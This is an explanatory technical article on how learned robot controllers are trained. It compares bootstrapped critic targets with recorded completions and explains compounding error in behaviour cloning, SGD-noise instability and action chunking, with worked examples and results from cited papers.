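# Learned Robot Control and Self-Generated Error: Bootstrapped Targets Compared with Ground-Truth Completions

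## What a learned controller is trained to match, and where its own errors enter

A learned robot controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movement commands. Its settings come from data rather than hand-written rules. Training compares the function's output with a target in many situations and adjusts the settings to narrow the gap. The target may come from a recording of something that happened, or the training program may compute it partly from the function's own current output. Engineers have reason to prefer a recording, since the controller's mistakes cannot get into it. But using recordings may not make the robot safer, because the controller's errors can also come back to it by a second route that recorded targets do not block.

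Roboticists call the function a *policy*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions. A policy may fix one action for each state or give a probability to each possible action. The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. Sensors provide only part of it, called the *observation*. For example, a satellite positioning receiver may give a robot's position but not its heading.

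A policy runs in a *closed loop* when each action changes the next observation. The textbook's example is a quadrotor drone. An object detector processes about 30 camera frames a second, a planner updates the path about 10 times a second, and a flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second, each using the newest information available. A learned policy may replace one of these parts or the whole chain. The drone needs the loop to correct for a gust, but the loop also feeds the policy's errors back to it, because a wrong command puts the drone in the wrong place and the next command has to start from there.

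A *trajectory* is a sequence of observations, actions and outcomes. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that an expert (a person or an existing control program) produced to show how a task should be done. Designers can give each step a *reward*, which scores progress at the task, and a *cost*, which here counts safety violations such as collisions. Control engineers often use "cost" for everything a controller should minimise, so that reward is cost with the sign reversed. Researchers in safe learning keep the two separate so that fast work cannot make up for a collision. A trajectory's *return* is the sum of its rewards. The sum of the rewards still to come from a given step is the *return-to-go*, and the same sum for costs is the *cost-to-go*. A *critic* is a second learned function that estimates one of these future sums from the present state.

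*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy to collect reward, normally by trial and error. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains it on a fixed dataset, without new trials. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the example of ships in the Singapore Strait, where nobody can let a learning program experiment but position logs of past traffic are plentiful. Each entry in such a dataset holds a state, the action taken, the reward, the cost and the next state.

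### Targets read from a recording

A *ground-truth completion* is a target read from recorded data, consisting of whatever followed a given moment. The simplest is the next action, as in *behaviour cloning*, where the policy receives a recorded observation and is trained to reproduce the demonstrator's action. Gammelli and colleagues treat this as an ordinary regression problem, with mean squared error as one common measure of the difference between the two actions. The target can also be a recorded action sequence, in which case the policy must produce several future actions, or an entire trajectory, from one observation.

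Later observations can also be targets, though usually for a model of how the world responds rather than for the policy. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) fit a *dynamics model* to recorded states and actions, each paired with the state that came next. The remaining kind of target is the recorded return or cost, which is the sum a trajectory actually collected from a given step to its end. It can be used to train a critic or to improve behaviour cloning, for instance by keeping only the few per cent of demonstrations with the highest returns.

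All of these targets accurately describe what happened, but not necessarily what should have happened or what a new policy would achieve. If the demonstrator cut a corner, a policy that matches the recording perfectly will cut it too. A recorded cost likewise reflects the behavior of whoever was in control at the time. *Transitive RL*, a 2025 paper on learning from fixed datasets, describes a critic trained on recorded outcomes as a "behavioral" value function, which learns the distances to a goal that the dataset's own trajectories achieved. A new policy that acts differently may do better or worse than the critic's estimate.

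### Targets computed from the model's own output

A *self-generated target* contains some of the model's own output. The main kind is easiest to see beside its recorded counterpart, in the training of a critic. Write rₜ for the reward at step t, xₜ for the state, V for the critic, and γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The *Monte Carlo target* is the recorded return-to-go:

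Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … (to the end of the episode)

The *one-step bootstrapped target* keeps the first term and puts the critic's estimate in place of the rest:

rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁)

Either target can drive the same update, which moves the critic's estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

V(xₜ) ← V(xₜ) + α(target − V(xₜ))

For a safety critic, costs replace rewards. Training on the bootstrapped target is called *temporal-difference learning*. The target uses one observed step and relies on the critic's current estimate, including its errors, for everything after that step.

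Suppose a robot arm reaching towards a shelf knocks it at step 4 and carries on, so the five recorded steps have costs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), the recorded cost-to-go at step 1 is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. If an untrained critic estimates a cost-to-go of 0.2 at every step, the bootstrapped target at step 1 is the observed cost plus the estimate for step 2, or 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, which does not include the cost of the collision.

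Later updates do carry it back. The table shows repeated passes over this one recording. Each pass replaces every estimate with its bootstrapped target, computed from the previous pass's estimates.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded cost-to-go | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Critic before training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
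| After pass 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| After pass 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| After pass 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After pass 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After pass 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The collision's effect on the critic's estimates moves back one step per pass. It reaches step 1 on the fourth pass, when the estimate there still includes the critic's original error of 0.2. One more pass removes the error. With an α below 1 the process is slower, and a policy that relies on the critic in the meantime treats the approach to the collision as nearly harmless.

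The recorded target is not always better than the bootstrapped one. If one such approach in five ends in a knock, the correct expected cost at step 1 is 0.2, and the recorded 1 reflects chance in this particular run. Usually, the Monte Carlo target is right on average but noisy, while the bootstrapped target is steadier but takes on any bias the critic has. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) gives a robotic example, in which the critic estimates the probability that a robot will complete its task. On LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, bootstrapping scored 0.87 on a measure of consistency over time, against 0.24 for training on the recorded final outcome. Bootstrapping made the signal smoother along the trajectory but did not reduce the mean squared error, which was almost the same for both methods (0.06 with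 bootstrapping and 0.05 with recorded outcomes).

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, distinguishes an episode that ends under the rules of the task, perhaps because of a safety violation, from one where data collection merely stopped. The bootstrapped target drops the estimate of future cost in the first case and keeps it in the second. A purely recorded target contains no such estimate, so if the arm's log had stopped after step 3, its recorded cost-to-go would have been 0 at every step, and training on that log could not have revealed the collision.

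### Two feedback loops

Bootstrapping creates a loop during training. Each update uses the critic's output to compute a target and changes the critic to match that target more closely, and the changed critic is then used to compute the next target. A separate closed loop exists at run time, regardless of how the policy was trained, because each action changes the next observation, which determines the next action.

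When a model is trained on recorded targets, its errors cannot affect those targets, because the recorded numbers stay the same however wrong the model is. Errors can still feed back at run time. A cloned policy's actions affect its later inputs, so small errors can accumulate until the robot is in situations that the demonstrations never covered, a mismatch that Gammelli and colleagues discuss as *covariate shift*. Bootstrapped targets let the model's errors feed back into training, and this can also do damage indirectly at run time. If the critic underestimates a cost, the policy comes to favour a risky action, and the robot then faces the consequences.

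Who produced the situations in the training data is a separate choice, and it affects the run-time loop more directly. The two choices together give four combinations.

| | Target recorded or supplied from outside | Target computed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Situations recorded from someone else's control** | Behaviour cloning | Offline temporal-difference learning |
| **Situations produced by the controller itself** | Expert correction | Training on imagined rollouts |

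Behaviour cloning does not use its own estimates in its training targets, but it gets no practice in the situations its own errors lead to. Offline temporal-difference learning also lacks this practice, and its targets depend partly on its own estimates. For each recorded transition, the algorithms that Brahmanage and Kumar build on compute the target by adding the recorded reward to the discounted estimate for the recorded next state. These algorithms use only actions in the dataset, since there is no data to support estimates for actions nobody tried.

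In expert correction, the robot's behaviour determines which states are added to the training data, but it has no influence on the target actions, which an expert supplies. In DAgger, the best-known version, the robot runs its current policy, an expert labels the states it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together.

Imagined rollouts are trajectories that a learned dynamics model generates while the policy acts inside it, so both the situations and the predicted consequences come from models. Vignola and colleagues reduce the risk from a wrong model by drawing several plausible ones and requiring the policy to meet the safety constraint in all of them. Their dynamics model learns from recorded next states, so one robot can combine two cells of the table. The classification applies to each learned component, so a paper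 that describes its whole system as "trained on real data" may still include a self-generated target.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Most of the literature on safe reinforcement learning means by "safe" that average cost stays within a budget. If cₜ is the cost at step t and d the *cost budget*, the most that an episode may cost on average, the condition is

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T₋₁] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over many episodes and T is the number of steps. Benchmarks often divide the measured cost by the budget, and the resulting *normalized cost* counts as safe at 1 or below. The condition is weaker than everyday usage suggests. With a budget of 1, a controller that completes nine clean episodes and has ten collisions in the tenth passes exactly. As *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, a policy can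 meet the budget in expectation "while still producing isolated unsafe actions". It also matters when the condition applies. Many algorithms promise it only for the finished policy, whereas Vignola and colleagues require it, with high probability, of every policy the robot runs while it is still learning.

A stricter meaning is that the robot never crosses a given limit, which is easy to confuse with a limit on an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a widely used rule about avoiding unsafe states, but its formula limits the expected (discounted) number of visits to them, and only a threshold of zero would forbid every visit. Checking only the current state is also not enough, because at step 3 the arm has touched nothing but may already be moving too fast to stop. Brahmanage and Kumar call a state unrecoverable when no sequence of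 future actions can prevent an eventual violation. Given a safety indicator h(x) that is zero or negative in safe states, a state is lastingly safe when some policy keeps h at or below zero at every later step. Methods of this kind generally estimate that condition with a learned value function, or critic, so in practice enforcing an absolute limit depends on how accurate the critic is. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts budgets on expected cost with another approach, which checks each command before the robot carries it out, usually with a *control barrier function*, a mathematical description of a safe region that rules out commands leading out of it.

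Harm in use is the meaning that matters to people near the machine. In a draft revision of its general machinery safety standard, the international standards body ISO (2025) defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and risk as the combination of its probability and severity. European law takes a similar view of risk. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the 2023 regulation, a third party must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Neither a cost budget nor a software limit measures harm in this sense. A cost that adds 1 for every contact gives the same score to a brushed sleeve and a crushed hand. The probability of either depends on how often someone stands within reach of the arm, which a simulator's cost function may not represent.

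## How small errors grow when a cloned controller runs

In behaviour cloning, a policy's own errors do not enter its training targets, but they do affect the situations it meets once it controls the robot. How much these errors grow depends on the length of the task, whether actions are discrete or continuous, and above all how the robot and the policy together respond to a small deviation.

### A driving network and the quadratic bound

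Engineers met the problem in one of the earliest learned controllers for a real vehicle. Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, from the late 1980s, described a three-layer neural network that turned images from a camera and a laser range finder into a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on simulated images, and it followed real roads under some field conditions in a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he later trained the network on a human driver's reactions instead, and it learned to steer a modified Chevrolet van in under five minutes.

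A competent driver keeps to the centre of the road, so, as Pomerleau pointed out, a network trained on live recordings gets no examples of recovering from a misalignment. It will need them as soon as its own steering lets the van drift. Simulated images can avoid this problem because a program can draw the road as it looks from a badly placed vehicle.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the problem a mathematical form, with a bound that grows as the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. On states taken from the expert's own runs, the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability e, averaged over the steps. The bound then follows in four steps:

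1. Until its first mistake, the policy does what the expert would do. It therefore visits the expert's states, where the measured error rate e applies.
2. The probability of at least one mistake during the run is at most the sum of the T per-step probabilities, which is eT.
3. After a mistake, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers. In the worst case the policy then incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, or at most T altogether.
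4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T = eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of any mistake is at most 0.1 and a mistake adds at most 100 to the total loss, so the bound is 10. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound from 10 to 40.

Whether the cost reaches 10 depends on when the mistakes occur. If they all fall on the first step, where the policy then errs one time in ten, the expected extra cost can be exactly 10. If they are spread evenly, the first mistake typically comes about halfway through the run, and the worst case is about 5. The bound also assumes that the robot never recovers. A human driver who drifts half a metre steers back, but a cloned policy can do so only if it has learned how. Having an expert label the states that the policy itself reaches can reduce the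 growth to linear in T, provided the expert could recover from a single mistake at little extra cost.

### When the error is a distance

The quadratic bound counts each action as right or wrong, but most robot commands are continuous. A predicted joint speed almost never exactly equals the expert's, so e is effectively 1 and the bound becomes T², which is useless because the total cost cannot exceed T. For continuous commands, it makes more sense to measure how large each error is and how it changes over later steps.

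A one-line model is enough to see the possibilities. Let xₜ be the robot's distance in millimetres from the demonstrated path at step t, and let

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + e

where e now stands for the distance that the policy's error adds at every step, and a for the factor by which the existing deviation changes from one step to the next. A robot that starts on the path has, after n steps, deviated by e(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). The table gives the result for e = 1 mm.

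| | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1.9 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.0 mm |
| a = 1 | 5 mm | 10 mm | 25 mm | 5 cm |
| a = 1.2 | 7.4 mm | 26 mm | 47 cm | about 45 m |

At a = 0.5, each deviation halves before the next step, and the total levels off at e/(1 − a), or 2 mm, however long the robot runs. At a = 1, old errors stay the same size and new ones add to them. At a = 1.2, each deviation grows by 20% at every step. A real arm would hit something or reach the end of its travel long before it was 45 metres off, and the linear model would then no longer apply.

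Control engineers call the first case *stable* and the last *unstable*. In the unstable case, better training helps little. Reducing e from a millimetre to a micrometre delays a given deviation by only about 38 steps, because 1.2³⁸ is about 1,000. In the stable case, the same reduction makes the deviation permanently a thousand times smaller.

The factor a depends on both the robot and the policy. Suppose that a deviation is multiplied by b at each step without correction, and that the policy's command subtracts k times the deviation. Then a = b − k. A machine with b = 1.2 is unstable by itself, but an expert who corrects with k = 0.7 brings a down to 0.5. Suppose this expert's recordings never stray more than 0.1 mm from the path. The commands of a clone that has learned no correction (k = 0) then differ from the expert's by at most 0.07 mm on every recorded state. The clone's error on held-out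 recordings, meaning demonstrations kept out of training for testing, is tiny even though its a is 1.2. Recordings that stay closer to the path give less information about k.

### Exponential growth on a machine that is stable by itself

A natural remedy is to use only machines that settle down when left alone. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this is not enough. Their assumptions are generous to the learner. The expert is deterministic, and its action varies smoothly with the state. The machine is also deterministic and smooth, and it is stable in a strong sense. Take two runs with states x and x′ and commands u and u′. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

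‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where k runs from 1 to t. In words, the effect of any difference in starting point or command fades exponentially. The one-line model with a = 0.5 meets this condition with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The theorem requires it twice, of the machine alone and of the machine under the expert's control. The learner has n recorded demonstrations of T steps each, cannot try anything out, and does not know the equations of the machine.

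Under these conditions there are families of tasks on which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to about ε, a number that shrinks as n grows. Yet for any learning method that produces what the paper calls a *simple* policy, at least one task in the family gives an execution error, the extra cost when the policy runs, of at least

constant × min(1.05ᵀε, 1/(ML²))

Here L limits how steeply the policy's average action may change with the state, and M limits how sharply. The growth factor is about 11 for 50 steps, 131 for 100 and 17,000 for 200, as long as the error stays below the cap on the right. More data helps only slowly. In a version of the construction where ε falls as 1/n, doubling the run from 100 steps to 200 requires about 131 times as many demonstrations to keep the lower bound from rising.

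The proof uses two imaginary machines, A and B, that produce indistinguishable recordings. The state has two main coordinates, and the demonstrations contain no information about how the expert responds to a deviation along one of them. For one setting of the construction, a policy that copies the demonstrated actions multiplies such a deviation at every step by 1.2 + q on A and by q − 0.95 on B, where q is the policy's learned response to the deviation. The deviation shrinks on A only if q is between −2.2 and −0.2, and on B only if q is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges do not overlap, so whatever value training produces, the deviation grows on at least one machine. The experts use −1.2 on A and 0.95 on B, which removes a deviation in one step, but either expert would lose control of the other's machine.

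Without control, both machines would come to rest. In Machine A, motion along the other coordinate damps the deviation, but the demonstrated actions cancel that coupling. A faithful imitator therefore removes the natural damping without having learned the correction that the expert supplies in its place. Some runs begin in a region where the expert's action is too complicated a function to learn exactly from a finite number of demonstrations, and the resulting small error causes the initial deviation.

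Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. During a single training run of ordinary cloning, error on held-out demonstrations fell while the policy performed worse when run, so selecting the checkpoint with the lowest validation error would have meant selecting one of the worst. On long runs, the cloned policy did worse than random commands or no commands at all. Both alternatives caused larger errors at first, but the system's own stability kept those errors from building up.

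The theorem restricts the policy and the data but not the training method, so it covers more than cloning. It also applies to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations, if the learner cannot interact further with the machine, and to offline reinforcement learning, even when the learner knows the cost function. On these tasks, it makes no difference whether an algorithm matches recorded actions or trains a critic on bootstrapped targets, because both learn from situations that someone else's control produced, and neither can determine from them what q should be.

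The result applies only to "simple" policies, which use just the current state, have an average action that changes smoothly, and add the same randomness, if any, in every state. If any one of these restrictions is dropped, the construction no longer works. For example, a policy with memory can use the machine's response to its last command to identify which machine it is controlling. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in stages, did better than ordinary cloning in the simulations, and predicting several actions at a time helped further. For smooth policies with more general kinds of randomness, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the execution error still either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with extra data than the training error does.

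If the machine may be unstable without control, and the state has enough dimensions for the length of the task, the lower bound on error is proportional to 2ᵀε until it reaches a constant. This bound holds for every policy that a learner could build from the demonstrations, including those with memory, randomness or abrupt switches. For a task of ten steps, the factor 2ᵀ is 1,024.

These worst-case theorems show that bad tasks exist but not how common they are, and they assume a learner that knows less about the machine than most engineers do. Someone who knows the machine's equations can in principle consider only policies that stabilise it. When the learned policy does stabilise the machine, the execution error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the training error, however long the task. This bound is the counterpart of the e/(1 − a) in the one-line model. Varied demonstrations also help.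 If the expert keeps the machine stable and the recorded states spread smoothly over a region instead of lying along a thin line, even plain cloning of a smooth policy avoids the exponential growth, because the data include the expert's response to deviations in every direction. Small random disturbances during recording can provide that spread.

### Why discrete actions behave differently

A result from the year before appears to contradict this. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that task length may not harm behaviour cloning at all, given the right training loss. This loss is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action. It is the usual loss for language models, which choose from a finite list of words or word fragments.

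The simplest case shows how a bound on the learner's error can be independent of the length of the task. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses from a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. The learner has 2,000 recorded runs and keeps any candidate that reproduces every action in all of them. A candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of runs passes this test with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. At p = 0.0084 that is about one in 20 million, so the chance that any of the million candidates is at least that bad and still passes is about 5 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the chosen policy follows the expert from start to finish in more than 99 per cent of runs.

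This calculation does not use the number of steps, T. If the reward for a whole run lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is below 0.0084 whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, the loss is at most 0.0084T. Ross and Bagnell's argument gives a bound proportional to T² because it starts from an error rate per step and multiplies by T to cover the whole run. Here the recordings test whole runs directly, so that factor of T disappears.

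All of this depends on the policy matching the expert's action exactly. A policy that picks the same chess move as the expert leaves the same position on the board, so no error carries over to the next move. With continuous actions, a learned policy can't match the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, using n noiseless samples. A learner can reduce the average error to about 1/n, but the probability that its answer at a new point differs from the true value stays at 1. Log loss does not solve this problem when the expert is deterministic, because it controls a distance between probability distributions that in this setting amounts to counting how often the actions differ at all.

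The two results are compatible. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match the expert's behaviour in a strict sense, and show that long tasks are then no harder. The later paper concerns deterministic continuous control, where the learner can only approximate the expert's behaviour, and shows the effect that a small remaining difference can have.

Errors can still grow when continuous commands are sorted into bins. Even a policy that always picks the right bin makes rounding errors, unless the demonstrator's commands were limited to the values the bins represent. With bins 1 mm wide, the rounding error can be as large as 0.5 mm. In the one-line model with a = 1.2, a constant error of that size produces a deviation of more than 20 metres after 50 steps.

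### Training noise that barely changes the validation error

Worst-case constructions leave open whether errors grow similarly on ordinary tasks. Block, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* with simulated walking and running robots, making the cloning problem as easy as they could. Both the simulator and the expert, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, were deterministic. The researchers recorded 1,000 expert runs of up to 1,000 steps each, using 900 for training and 100 for validation. The cloned networks could represent the expert's policy, so neither a shortage of data nor a weak model could explain poor results.

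On the Walker2d task, in which a two-legged figure has to walk, the validation error declined smoothly during training, but the reward fluctuated. Between successive training updates, the reward could change by more than half of its maximum while the validation error moved by less than 1 per cent of its range. In one run, the policy earned 85 per cent of the expert's reward after 115,000 updates and 54 per cent after 120,000.

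The swings came from randomness in training. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) adjusts a network after each small random batch of examples, here 32 at a time, so every update contains some noise. This noise barely changes any single predicted action, but the closed loop can magnify its effect enormously over a run of 1,000 steps. In the one-line model, a factor a of 0.99 shrinks a deviation to less than a ten-thousandth of its size in 1,000 steps, whereas 1.01 multiplies it by about 21,000. A tiny update can be enough to move a from one side of 1 to the other. A walking robot is less regular than this model, since its feet strike the ground and a slight loss of balance can end in a fall.

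Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training procedure. Fresh expert data at every step, different network sizes, and standard precautions against overfitting did not stop the swings. Larger batches and a faster reduction of the learning rate (the size of each update) helped, as one would expect if noise in the updates causes the swings, but they made training slower or required more computation.

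The cheapest effective remedy was to average the weights. Alongside the network in training, the program keeps a second copy and after each update moves it a small fraction γ of the way towards the current weights θ:

θ_avg ← (1 − γ)θ_avg + γθ

The averaged copy, known as an *exponential moving average*, does not affect training and needs no extra data. The table gives the main results, with rewards scaled so that the expert's average is 1. "Swing" is the range of the average reward over the middle half of training. Averaging did not change the final validation error in any row.

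| Task and network | Final validation error | Final reward, no averaging | Swing, no averaging | Swing, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, Transformer | 0.013 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Walker2d, plain network | 0.016 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Hopper, plain network | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, plain network | 0.011 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Ant, plain network | 0.052 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
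| Humanoid, plain network | 0.020 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the two Walker2d rows, averaging removed more than four-fifths of the swing, while the validation error stayed the same to three decimal places. A team that relied on validation error would have had no reason to prefer the averaged policy. The effect is not universal. Ant and Humanoid swung little even without averaging, and HalfCheetah never came near the expert, finishing at 0.60 without averaging and 0.54 with it. On Walker2d, both networks also ended at the expert's level without averaging, because the noise disappeared as the learning rate fell to zero. The danger is greatest for a policy taken from the middle of training or trained on few demonstrations. With 200 recordings instead of 900, the plain network's average reward in mid-training was 0.80 without averaging and 0.93 with it.

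The experiments measured reward and did not count safety violations. For a walking robot, though, a sudden collapse in reward may well be a fall, and the averaging results suggest that some falls come from the last few training updates before the controller was saved.

### What a low held-out error can and cannot establish

Held-out error is not worthless. For the plain network on Walker2d it fell from 0.085 with 10 recorded runs to 0.041 with 50 and 0.023 with 200, and the final reward rose from 0.32 to 0.55 and then to 1.00. A large error is a fair warning that a policy has not learned the task. Among policies that have more or less learned it, small differences in error are a poor guide to which will run well. Comparisons between tasks are worse still. HalfCheetah had the lowest error in the table and the lowest reward, while Ant had nearly five times the error and almost matched the expert.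 (The robots differ in their joints and commands, so the error figures are not on a common scale, which is itself a reason not to set one threshold for all of them.)

An engineer needs to know how the closed loop treats deviations to turn a held-out error into a safety margin. If a is at most 0.5 and no single error exceeds 1 mm, the robot stays within 2 mm of the path, so a clearance of 5 mm is ample. But validation normally reports the average error, not the largest. A controller that predicts perfectly on 99 states and is off by 10 cm on the hundredth has an average error of 1 mm. The 1 mm limit must also hold on the states the robot will actually visit. Held-out demonstrations come from the same expert as the training data, so they cover the same narrow range of situations and provide almost no information about recovery.

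Without a reliable value for a, the only direct evidence comes from running the policy, preferably from disturbed starting positions as well as normal ones. The test has to use the exact weights that will control the robot, because a neighbouring checkpoint with the same validation error may behave quite differently. Block and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint from 20 starting conditions, which is enough to detect large swings in reward but too few to show that collisions are rare. If 20 independent runs produced no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in seven, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

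## Predicting several recorded actions at once

The exponential growth in the previous section comes from a policy that responds wrongly to its own deviations. One way to limit this growth is to make the policy respond less often. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts several future actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives another. The training targets are still recorded actions, but at run time the control loop closes once per chunk instead of once per step.

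### A longer completion as the target

Behaviour cloning pairs each recorded observation oₜ with the recorded action aₜ. Chunking pairs it with the next n recorded actions, and training maximises

Σ log π(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ | oₜ)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to that sequence of actions after seeing oₜ, and the sum runs over every moment in the recordings. With n = 20 and 20 steps a second, each target covers a full second of movement. Each recorded action also serves as a target many times over: it is the first action after one observation, the second action after the observation before that, and so on up to the twentieth.

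At run time the policy predicts n actions, the robot carries out the first k, and the program discards the rest and gives the policy a new observation. With k = 1 this is ordinary step-by-step control. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) note in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that k is often about half of n. Between observations the robot runs *open loop*, meaning that nothing it senses can change the policy's commands.

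*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) traces action chunking in its present form to two papers from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy. According to *PACE* (2026), ACT smooths overlapping chunks together, while Diffusion Policy executes a fixed number of actions before predicting again. Nearly every large robot-training project since ACT has used chunks.

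### When a longer chunk stops errors from growing

The one-line model of the previous section shows how fewer observations can help. Suppose a machine halves any deviation at each step by itself, and a clone has learned to push the wrong way, adding 0.7 times the deviation it observes. If the clone observes the deviation at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 each step, and 1 mm becomes about 9 metres after 50 steps.

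Now suppose the clone chooses several commands from one observation, and its commands fit a mistaken model of the machine in which the deviation halves at each step under the clone's control. After observing a deviation of 1 mm, it commands pushes of 0.7 mm, 0.35 mm, 0.175 mm and so on. The real deviation then changes as follows.

| Steps since the observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
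| Deviation | 1.2 mm | 0.95 mm | 0.65 mm | 0.25 mm | 0.015 mm |

The first push increases the deviation, but later pushes get smaller and the machine's damping outweighs them. With five actions per chunk, the deviation shrinks to a quarter of its size between observations. After 50 steps it is about a millionth of a millimetre, even though the clone's response is as wrong as before.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general version of this for a deterministic machine and expert, with a policy that observes the full state. Their theorem has four conditions:

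1. The machine is stable without control, in the strong sense of the previous section, with constants C and ρ.
2. The policy's steepness has a limit, again called L.
3. The chunk contains the actions that the policy would take if it ran inside some model of the machine, and the policy keeps that model stable. The model need not resemble the real machine, and it may be only implicit in the network.
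4. The robot executes enough actions per chunk, more than log(p)/log(1/ρ), where p is a polynomial in L and C.

The run-time error is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's own states, where the constant does not depend on the task's length and both errors are sums of squares over the whole run. The required chunk is usually short because its length grows only with the logarithm of L and C, and making it much longer brings little further benefit.

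The fourth condition applies to the actions executed rather than those predicted, so a policy that predicts 32 actions but executes only one is again subject to the exponential lower bound. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Tool Hang, one of the hardest tasks in the simulated Robomimic benchmark. They trained networks to predict 4, 8, 16 or 32 actions. The number predicted made some difference, but executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success. The third condition is harder to check because ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

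Whether the first condition holds depends largely on the type of command. Many robot arms accept a target position, and a fast low-level controller drives the joints towards it, so the arm settles without corrections from the policy. Chunking can do harm on a machine that needs constant correction. If deviations grow by 20 per cent a step, a disturbance just after an observation is 38 times larger after 20 steps, and even a perfect policy cannot respond in the meantime. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot from the previous section, Zhang and colleagues found the effect of plain chunking "disastrous". For unstable machines, they propose disturbing the expert while recording the data.

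### An old observation can work as well as a chunk

A common explanation for why chunking helps is that a policy that chooses ten actions at a time makes a tenth as many decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with a *delayed policy*, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. This policy needs no extra training because it uses the chunking network's existing predictions. To act on an observation five steps old, it gives the network that observation and takes the sixth predicted action.

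The table shows success rates in per cent on simulated manipulation tasks. Libero-90 is a suite of 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and the Robomimic tasks have 200 each. All the networks learned to predict 20 actions, so the first four columns differ only in how the robot used the predictions. The chunked policies executed ten actions at a time. The delayed policies used the best delay tried, which was five steps on Libero-90 and two or four on Robomimic.

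| Task | Single-step | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay | Five chunked networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 88.3 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 41.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 87.6 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy beat the chunked policy while making ten times as many decisions, so chunking cannot have worked there by shortening the effective task. On Tool Hang, the delayed policy recovered about half of chunking's gain over single-step control.

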